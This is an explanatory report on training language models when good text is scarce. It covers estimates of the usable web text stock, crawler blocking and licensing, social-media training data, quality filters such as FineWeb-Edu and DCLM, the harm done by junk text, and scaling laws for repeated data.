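# Training language models on social media posts and low-quality web text when good text runs short

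## Why good training text is scarce and what developers use instead

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people have written. Developers gather most of it from the public web and add books, scientific papers and computer code. The largest training sets contain tens of trillions of words, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Only a small part of the text online is informative and well written, and many owners of such text now block the programs that collect it.

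A developer who needs more good text than is available can repeat the good text or have a model write more. The developer can also accept lower-quality text, such as social media posts or web pages that a quality filter (a rule or program that scores documents and selects which to keep) would normally discard. These posts and pages cost little and are abundant, but experiments on how they affect a model have so far had mixed results.

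### Tokens and the stages of training

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and average about four characters in English. A post on X that fills the standard 280-character limit is roughly 70 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take about 14 billion such posts.

Pre-training is the first stage and by far the longest. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token a little more probable. Researchers call the average error the loss, and lower is better. Nobody marks the text as true, kind or well written at this stage. A model learns chemistry and the tone of an angry comment thread by the same procedure, so its developer's main control over what it learns is the choice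 of text.

Developers can also resume next-token training of a finished model on new text, which is called continual pre-training. The added training can be as large as a full pre-training run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built by training its earlier K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in 2025, it called a related step "mid-training", in which specialised datasets improve particular skills before the last stage begins.

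That last stage, post-training, includes instruction tuning and preference training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that human or automatic judges rate higher. Most of the text is produced specifically for this training. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) describes question-and-answer pairs that its research team produced, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed.

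Replacement text can enter at any of these points, but its share of the training data differs greatly between them. A hundred billion tokens of social media posts would make up a third of one percent of a 30-trillion-token pre-training set. In a continual pre-training run, the same posts might be the only data, and the model trains on them last. Researchers outside the large companies mostly study continual pre-training because they cannot pay for full pre-training of a large model. Their results therefore tend to describe what happens when posts are concentrated at the end of training, whereas a company short of text would more likely mix them in from the start. Raw posts have little place in post-training, though a forum thread with ranked replies can supply ready-made questions and preferred answers.

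### How much usable text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated an 80% chance that language models would fully use this stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. Full use means that a single training run is as large as the whole stock.

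The 300 trillion are "effective" tokens, and the word matters. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) set out the calculation in the underlying paper, which they first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024. They begin with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find, and estimate its size in year *y* as

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

Here N is the number of pages (about 250 billion, inferred from the size of Google's index), B the bytes of plain text on an average page (about 7,000), T the tokens per byte (about a quarter) and g the yearly growth rate from the base year y₀ (between 0 and 10%). For 2024 this gives a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because Google's index could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

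Villalobos and colleagues make two adjustments to the raw stock of text to estimate the effective stock. First, they exclude text that does not help a model. They assume, based on two earlier filtering experiments, that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss in performance. Second, they multiply what remains, because training on the same text more than once can improve a model. An earlier fit suggested that repetition could at most make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. The paper lowers the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of epochs, or full passes over the training set.

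A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens, and counting those three times gives 300 trillion. By this rough arithmetic, the public web holds closer to 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text.

Researchers have no agreed measure of text quality. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition they call vague, under which one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it produces a better model at a similar dataset size. They expect a model trained on books or Wikipedia to outperform one trained on YouTube comments. Under this definition, quality depends on the tests a developer cares about, so text that is useless for one purpose can be valuable for another.

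Forecasting the date also requires projecting demand, for which the paper averages two projections. One extends the past trend, in which the largest training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year and stood at around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from the computing power C, in arithmetic operations, that developers are expected to afford, and applies a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training text. Under this law, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the best dataset size is D = √(20C/6). In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

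Many developers "overtrain" by making the model smaller and feeding it more text than the scaling law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This uses up the available text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues expected all the available text to be used by 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and by 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

These dates are uncertain because they depend on judgments about how much of the web's text developers can use. The 2022 version of the analysis counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and projected that developers would run out by 2024. Within two years the estimate rose thirtyfold, although the number of tokens on the web had not changed much. It rose because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages trained better models than curated collections of books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. A better way of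 salvaging poor pages would change the estimate again.

### Training sets in 2026

The largest documented text collections are still well below the estimated stock. Meituan trained *LongCat-2.0* (mid-2026) on more than 35 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, and the larger of its two models was trained on 33 trillion. Smaller developers use much less. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes 17 trillion tokens of curated web text and synthetic (machine-generated) data, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes about 12.5 trillion, some 70% of it from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia publishes. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has the highest count, about 40 trillion, but that includes images and video.

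A run that used up 300 trillion tokens would be more than eight times the size of LongCat's. The documented sets have also grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. It had them growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which would have reached nearly 60 trillion in 2026. The companies with the biggest sets may not disclose them, or developers may now be spending their money on better text and longer post-training, but the public documents are not enough to tell.

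Either way, the figures give little support to the idea that leading developers already have to train on low-quality web text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering out batches of auto-generated and templated web pages and giving priority to scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents, in order to raise the average quality of an already huge collection. These developers face a shortage of excellent text well before they run out of acceptable text.

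Some people reject the premise of a shortage. In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for working with private data, estimates that developers have used less than 0.01% of all data. The remaining 180 zettabytes or more (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) sit with companies, governments and individuals. This estimate counts bytes of every kind, so it gives almost no indication of how much readable prose there is, and OpenMined has an interest in the conclusion. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, makes a more useful version of the argument. It accepts the figure of 300 trillion tokens and agrees that public text will soon run short, but argues that most valuable knowledge never reached the web and is instead in private files or in the heads of people who never wrote it down. By its account, AI companies already pay outside vendors roughly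 $7 billion a year for data and will pay more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

The Epoch estimate covers only public text, so none of this contradicts it. The underlying paper also includes a guess that closed content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Demand grows so fast that training on all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use it all, because training on private messages would violate the writers' privacy, rival companies control the separate pieces, and social media text is probably of substantially lower quality than ordinary web text. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words,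 for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Text that exists but is closed

News coverage often confuses exhausted text with restricted text. Text is exhausted when models have already learned what they can from it, and restricted when it exists but a developer isn't allowed or able to collect it. Money or a court ruling can lift a restriction, but neither helps with exhaustion.

The oldest tool for restricting access is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks certain crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request. Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, respects it, so a site that turns away Common Crawl's crawler disappears from many training sets at once. Around 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, according to OpenMined, and more than 60% of the language models published between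 2019 and 2023 relied on it.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, covered 14,000 web domains that appear in common training sets. It found that within a single year, new robots.txt rules had put about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, fully off limits to crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was about 28%, so the best-maintained sites were closing much faster than the rest. Terms of service restricted crawling on 45% of the dataset. Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

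In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues tested whether this loss affects models by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers left out the major publishers. These models are small by current standards, and more of the web has been closed off since the test. Still, the result is consistent with the web having plenty of substitutes for general text but few for expert text.

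Companies with money can pay to license text that is otherwise restricted. DeepSeek lists datasets licensed from third-party providers as one of its two categories of pre-training data. Reddit, whose forums cover almost every subject, told investors in early 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years, and it announced agreements with Google and OpenAI that same year. University groups and small companies can't afford such licences and must use the text that remains open.

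Chinese-language text is the clearest example of a shortage caused by restricted access. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. People in China write far more than that share suggests, but much of it is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share data with outside developers. Publishers have also begun to add bans on AI training. Stan concludes that AI laboratories are left to train on lower-quality sources, but does not measure how much poor text they use or how it affects their models.

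The Chinese government has responded with a plan to build up the supply. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, describes the plan as supporting Beijing's wider programme of bringing AI into industry. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives an official total of more than 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60% in three months. At four bytes a token, that would be over a thousand times Epoch's estimate of the world's usable public text, so most of it must be something other than prose. The fields on the official list (scientific research, manufacturing and healthcare) also suggest this.

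The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 is a closer substitute for missing web text. It is a curated collection that presumably adds books, magazine articles and government documents, according to Cowhig (2026) in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*. As that title indicates, text is selected partly for political acceptability, which is different from the quality that affects a model's abilities. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, presents the same campaign as a strength and describes data as "more winnable" for China than chips. Both descriptions can be true, because a national collection can give Chinese companies text that foreign companies lack even if the open Chinese web still has little good text.

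### Who trains on social media posts

Companies that own social networks have a supply of text that crawler restrictions don't affect. Meta is the most explicit about using it. Its transparency page lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the sources for its AI models, along with publicly available and licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on openness, records the same sources for Llama 4 Scout and the related Maverick model (about 22 trillion training tokens), as well as people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Meta excludes posts and comments not set to Public. It does not disclose what share of those tokens came from posts.

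X has a similar arrangement with xAI, its sister company under Elon Musk and the developer of the Grok models. X tells users that their public posts may be used to train Grok and lets them opt out. In June 2025, it changed its developer agreement to forbid outsiders from training foundation models on its content. LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, also trains on members' data by default and lets them opt out. In November 2025, it extended the practice to the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong, excluding private messages.

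Reddit sells access to its data and sues companies that it believes have stolen it. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. In October 2025 it sued the search company Perplexity and several firms that collect data from search results.

One company can therefore train on a post from any of these platforms for free, while another may have to pay for it and a third may not be allowed to use it. Legal access to posts doesn't show that they are useful for training. X and Meta would have reason to train on their users' posts even if good text were plentiful, since the posts are cheap, current and unavailable to competitors.

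### How much of it ends up in models

Developers disclosed more about the training data of older models. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, trained on 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations in many languages. By one count, user-generated text, including forums and question-and-answer sites, made up roughly 17% of The Pile, an open dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. PaLM was among the strongest models of its day, so a large share of conversation does not by itself ruin a model. However, Google did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without the conversations, so nobody can tell from PaLM whether they helped, hurt or made no difference.

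Records of this kind have become rare. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers in other fields, sorts models into three groups by how much their makers release. Makers of proprietary models keep both the model and its data private. Makers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters but usually do not publish the training text. A few projects release everything. DeepSeek's V4 is an open-weight model. Its model card lists "public data" and "licensed data" but does not give the share of either.

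Companies keep the training mixtures of current frontier models secret, so outsiders can't measure how many social media posts or low-quality pages those models were trained on, or whether the amount is rising as good text becomes harder to get.

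## How quality filters sort web text, and what the rejected text costs a model

Large companies also keep their filtering methods secret, but some smaller projects publish theirs in full. One of the best documented is FineWeb, an English web dataset from the AI company Hugging Face. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens left after each main step and trained more than 70 small models to see which steps helped. Other open datasets are built in similar steps: collecting pages, extracting their text, removing duplicates, applying fixed rules and, in many recent ones, scoring each page with a classifier (a small model that sorts documents).

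### From a crawl to clean text

FineWeb starts from 96 snapshots of the web in the Common Crawl archive. A stored page contains menus, cookie notices and links as well as the main article. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of every page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much menu text. Models trained on text that the researchers extracted with a better program scored higher. Some low-quality web text is therefore ordinary writing mixed with other page text that a poor extraction program failed to remove.

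The first filters discard adult sites, pages that a language detector does not confidently identify as English, and pages with abnormal word statistics or heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain.

Deduplication comes next. The program splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences, computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them and arranges the fingerprints in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. For pages that share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability of a match is

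P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program has a 77% chance of detecting two pages as duplicates if they are 75% alike, and a 98.8% chance if they are 85% alike. It keeps one page from each set of duplicates, which leaves 20 trillion tokens.

Removing more duplicates did not improve the FineWeb dataset. The first attempt, which deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved on no deduplication. It removed 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and bad formatting. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while much low-quality text appears only once. FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

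Fixed rules then cut the dataset from 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Some come from C4, an older web dataset. C4's most effective rule deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, but it removes around 30% of all tokens, so Penedo and colleagues left it out and looked for rules that remove less text. They compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the 2013 snapshot, tested 16 candidate rules and adopted three. The three rules remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens in a test snapshot and raised the average test score by about 1%.

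Such rules count characters and lines but ignore meaning, so a thread of helpful one-line replies typed without full stops would fail two of the three. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked how often common rules make this kind of mistake by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge 5,000 web pages. Depending on the rule, the model rated 31% to 65% of the discarded pages as worth keeping. The model is itself a kind of quality filter, so these figures measure disagreement between filters as much as error.

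### Two classifiers, two definitions of quality

The last step removes far more text than the fixed rules. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They specified school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to score all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, so this step discarded about 91% of the text that had passed every earlier filter.

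The other widely used classifier comes from DCLM, a 2024 research competition in which every entrant filters the same pool of Common Crawl pages. It is much simpler and uses only words and pairs of words. Its developers trained it to tell ordinary web pages from a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest of the collection comes from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple language. The classifier therefore gives high scores to text that resembles a clear answer to a question. The standard DCLM dataset keeps about the top 10% of pages.

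Suppose a player of an online game asks in a forum why better armour seems to make no difference. Another player replies with three paragraphs explaining how the game calculates damage, with worked examples. Under the FineWeb-Edu scoring instructions, a page earns its third point only if it suits educational use and introduces concepts from school curricula. This thread would probably score 1 or 2, so FineWeb-Edu would discard it. The DCLM classifier would probably keep it, because a question followed by a patient explanation closely resembles its reference text.

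The example is invented, but the two filters do differ in this way on real pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) applied both to the same collection of 200 billion tokens and had each select the top 15%. Pages about games made up 3.0% of the collection, 4.7% of the DCLM selection and 0.6% of the FineWeb-Edu selection. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the collection, 12.4% of the DCLM selection and 4.4% of the FineWeb-Edu selection.

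Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They trained models on random pages with the same mix as each filter's selection. These pages recovered 84% of the average gain in test scores for FineWeb-Edu and 35% for DCLM. FineWeb-Edu thus helps mostly by providing more science, health and history and less entertainment and sport, and it may reject a well-written page because of its subject. The DCLM classifier depends more on picking particular documents within each category. Which pages count as low quality therefore depends on the filter, and a page that one filter discards may be among another's best.

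### Which abilities depend on filtering

Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu by training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each, keeping everything else the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where random guessing would score 25%, the FineWeb model scored 33% and the FineWeb-Edu model 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 46% and 57%. These were large gains for the time, and FineWeb-Edu outperformed every other open web dataset in the comparison.

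Filtering also made the model worse at predicting informal text. Perplexity is derived from the loss, and lower values mean better predictions. On a sample of Reddit text, perplexity rose from 23.8 with FineWeb to 29.9 with FineWeb-Edu. It roughly doubled on two sets of Twitter posts, with the larger rise on posts in African American English. On research papers from one archive, it fell from 32.3 to 23.4. School-style exams do not measure how well a model predicts informal text, so a developer who chooses a filter by exam results alone will not notice the decline.

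Since 2025, studies have compared several filters at once and tested more abilities. Wettig and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, selected in different ways from the same 200 billion tokens, which had already been filtered by fixed rules and deduplicated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on a random selection and on selections by the two classifiers.

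| Test | What the questions cover | Random selection | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts and their use | 44.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday general knowledge | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
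| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Most of the gain from filtering is on science and exam questions. Scores on everyday scenes, practical tasks and social situations hardly change, and FineWeb-Edu slightly lowers all three. An unfiltered web page is about as likely as a filtered one to describe people cooking, arguing or fixing a bicycle, so a model can learn about these from either. Facts about chemistry are much rarer in ordinary web text.

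Some of the small differences in the table may be due to chance. Two training runs on the same dataset give slightly different results because the model starts from random values and reads the text in a random order. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models, with three runs for each combination of 25 versions of the training text and 14 model sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters. For the largest models, which trained on 100 billion tokens, the standard deviation between runs on the same text could be as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. The changes of one or two points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa are therefore too small to interpret, while the gains of eight to ten points on ARC are far too large to be chance.

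*DataDecide* also tests whether results from small models hold for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 datasets using models of 150 million parameters and compared the ranking with results from 1-billion-parameter models. The small-model ranking correctly identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. Distinguishing good datasets from bad ones took the least computing power on ARC and MMLU, while results on Social IQa remained hard to predict at every scale. This accuracy is useful to a developer who must choose among many filters with limited computing power. However, about one comparison in five was wrong when model size increased sevenfold, and leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

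The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 by training small models on various combinations of them. Better data produced a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency, while better model designs produced a 3.7-fold gain. The 12-fold estimate applies to a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model of roughly 300 million parameters under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule. It covers every difference between the old and new datasets, so filtering accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

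The newest comparison complicates the case for strict filtering rules. Yu and colleagues took 18 million web pages (17.7 billion tokens) and trained models on the text both as extracted and after filtering it with the rules of three well-known datasets. They combined the results of 22 tests into one score, where 0 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model size and training tokens | No rules | C4 rules | FineWeb rules | RefinedWeb rules |
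|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million, 8.2 billion | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
| 1.4 billion, 28.8 billion | 0.225 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.253 |
| 2.8 billion, 55.9 billion | 0.280 | 0.241 | 0.279 | 0.301 |

The C4 rules clearly hurt the largest model, and the FineWeb rules made no difference to it. The rules of RefinedWeb, a dataset from 2023, helped at the two larger sizes but were the worst choice at the smallest. Strict rules can hurt partly because they leave less text, which the model must then repeat more often. The C4 rules left 5.1 billion tokens, which the largest model went through about 11 times, versus about three times for the unfiltered text. A rule that is worthwhile when pages are plentiful can therefore be too strict when they are scarce.

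The same experiment measures the harm from bad pages more directly. ReScraper is a small model that keeps, edits, rewrites or deletes each page. Yu and colleagues left the deleted pages in, which increased the supply from 7.4 billion to 9.1 billion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model then scored 0.250 instead of 0.273 and did worse in every group of tests. The restored pages made up about 18% of the text and cancelled roughly half of ReScraper's advantage over using no rules, even though they gave the model more distinct text.

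### Forums, comment sections and spam in an optimised mixture

A quality filter evaluates pages one at a time. Wettig and colleagues also asked which kinds of page a training set should contain, and in what proportions. Their system, WebOrganizer, sorts web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. One format covers comment sections and discussion forums such as Reddit's. Others cover question-and-answer forums (such as Quora and Stack Exchange), user reviews, and spam.

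To find the best proportions, they trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mixture of 1 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions. They then fitted a statistical model to predict these results from the proportions alone, and used it to search for the mixture with the best predicted result. On 50 mixtures set aside for testing, the predicted ranking closely matched the real one, with a correlation of about 0.9.

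The table shows each format's percentage of the original collection, of the mixtures the search found for each test and for both tests together, and of the text the two classifiers select.

| Page format | Original | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
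| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Spam and user reviews disappear from the mixture for both tests together. Comment sections lose only about a quarter of their share, and question-and-answer forums more than triple theirs. Not all user-written text is therefore bad for a model, even when the goal is to pass exams. Forum answers explain things, which product reviews and adverts seldom do. The 1.3% of spam in the HellaSwag mixture does not show that spam helps, because the search favoured mixtures close to the original collection.

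The mixtures optimised for the two tests also differ greatly. The MMLU mixture contains more than six times the original share of science and technology pages, while the HellaSwag mixture contains about half that original share. Tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies improve HellaSwag scores. Optimising for conversation or humour would presumably produce yet another mixture, but nobody tried that in this experiment.

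Choosing the mixture of topics and formats worked about as well as filtering for quality. With both adjusted, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6% on the nine tests, compared with 54.2% for FineWeb-Edu and 51.6% for a random selection. Combining the two methods raised the average to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 56.1% with DCLM. To do this, the researchers fixed the proportions first and then took the highest-scoring pages of each kind. Wettig and colleagues caution that their mixtures depend on a fairly small number of runs with tiny models and may not suit larger ones.

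### How junk text displaces facts

The simplest explanation for the harm is dilution, in which bad text takes up training time that good text could have used. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express this by adding a quality term to a standard scaling law:

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Q is the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1; a dataset with 10% corrupted tokens has a Q of 0.9. Researchers estimate the remaining constants from experiments. One of them, E, is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. If quality falls from 1 to Q, a developer needs Q^(−γ/β) times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

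Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula by adding seven levels of artificial noise to translation data and to C4. Moderate noise did fairly little harm, and the effective amount of data shrank more slowly than the share of clean tokens. But artificial noise doesn't represent rejected web pages well, because those pages are mostly readable and contain facts and opinions. The WebOrganizer results also conflict with using a single number for quality, since the best text for one test was far from the best for another.

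Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a stronger effect than dilution. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because they chose these facts at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained and how much of it a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

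The researchers then added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk was also biographies, but of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared again. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so the models trained on eight times as much text in total. Yet they stored only about a twentieth as much of the useful information as models trained without junk. Even when each fact appeared 300 times, they stored only a third as much as the models without junk had stored after 100.

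The junk did harm because it contained an enormous number of facts that a model had little chance of learning, and training on them interfered with storing the rest. Dilution can't explain the harm, since the amount of useful text had not changed. Bad writing can't explain it either, because the junk had the same form as the useful biographies. When the junk described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models stored as many useful facts as before. If this carries over to real text, repetitive boilerplate should do less damage than text full of one-off details. Social media posts contain a lot of such details (names, dates, private jokes), but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test any posts.

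Allen-Zhu and Li repaired much of the damage by placing the same special token in front of every useful biography and leaving the junk unmarked. After training on each useful fact 100 times, models stored about ten times as much useful information as they had without the token, or roughly half as much as models trained without junk. After 300 times, they matched what the junk-free models had stored after 100. The models learned during training that facts following the token tended to recur, and stored those facts in preference to others, even though nothing in the token identified the text as valuable. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a web page's domain name in front of its text so that a model can similarly learn which sites are rich in knowledge.

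Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then drops the addresses for the last 10% so that the finished model works normally when a user doesn't supply one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo matched the average test performance of ordinary training with 33% less data. All the datasets in the study had already been filtered, so the result supports labelling in general more than adding rejected pages with labels. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start of a prompt also made the finished model less likely to produce harmful output.

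## Repeating good text or adding worse text

Source labels help a model use a mixed dataset, but its developer still has to decide how much lower-quality text to include. If the model has trained once on all the good text and there is computing left for more training, the developer can repeat the good text or add new pages that the quality filter rejected. (Rewriting those pages is a third option.) Training on a repeated token takes as much computing as training on a new one, so the better choice depends on how quickly good text loses value with repetition and how much value the new, lower-quality text has. Researchers know far more about the effects of repetition than about the value of lower-quality text.

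### The standard scaling law

Most work on this choice starts from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Subramanyam and colleagues added their quality term to this law, and the symbols mean the same here. A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. E is the loss that always remains, because nobody can predict every next word from the words before it.

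*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) estimates A at about 521, B at 1,488, E at 1.87 and both exponents at 0.35 for the web dataset C4. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.57, including about 0.35 from its limited size and about 0.35 from its limited text. Doubling the text reduces the contribution from limited text by 22%, but no amount of text brings this model's predicted loss below 2.22.

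The law assumes that every token is new to the model. A developer who is short of good text can't meet that condition.

### How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition does to the law. They replaced D with a smaller, "effective" number of tokens. If a dataset has U distinct tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, the effective number is

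U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. The values of the passes then form a geometric series, and the formula closely approximates its sum. The constant R* sets how fast the value falls, and its best-fit value of 15.4 makes each repeat worth about 6% less than the pass before it. However many times the model trains on the dataset, the effective number never exceeds 16.4 times U.

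The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Gains faded after about 16 passes. In some runs with more repetition, such as those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

By the formula, a developer with 1 trillion good tokens would have an effective total of about 3.7 trillion after 3 repeats, 6.6 trillion after 7, and 15.2 trillion after 39. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh low-quality token is worth half as much as a fresh good one. A trillion fresh low-quality tokens would then add 0.5 trillion effective tokens. The eleventh repeat of the good text adds 0.51 trillion and the twelfth adds 0.47 trillion, so the low-quality text becomes the better choice after about 11 repeats.

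The table compares three ways to use the same amount of training under these assumptions. All figures are in trillions of tokens, and the last three columns are effective totals.

| Tokens processed | Good text only, repeated | Good text once, then low-quality text | Good text up to 12 times, then low-quality text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
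| 40 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

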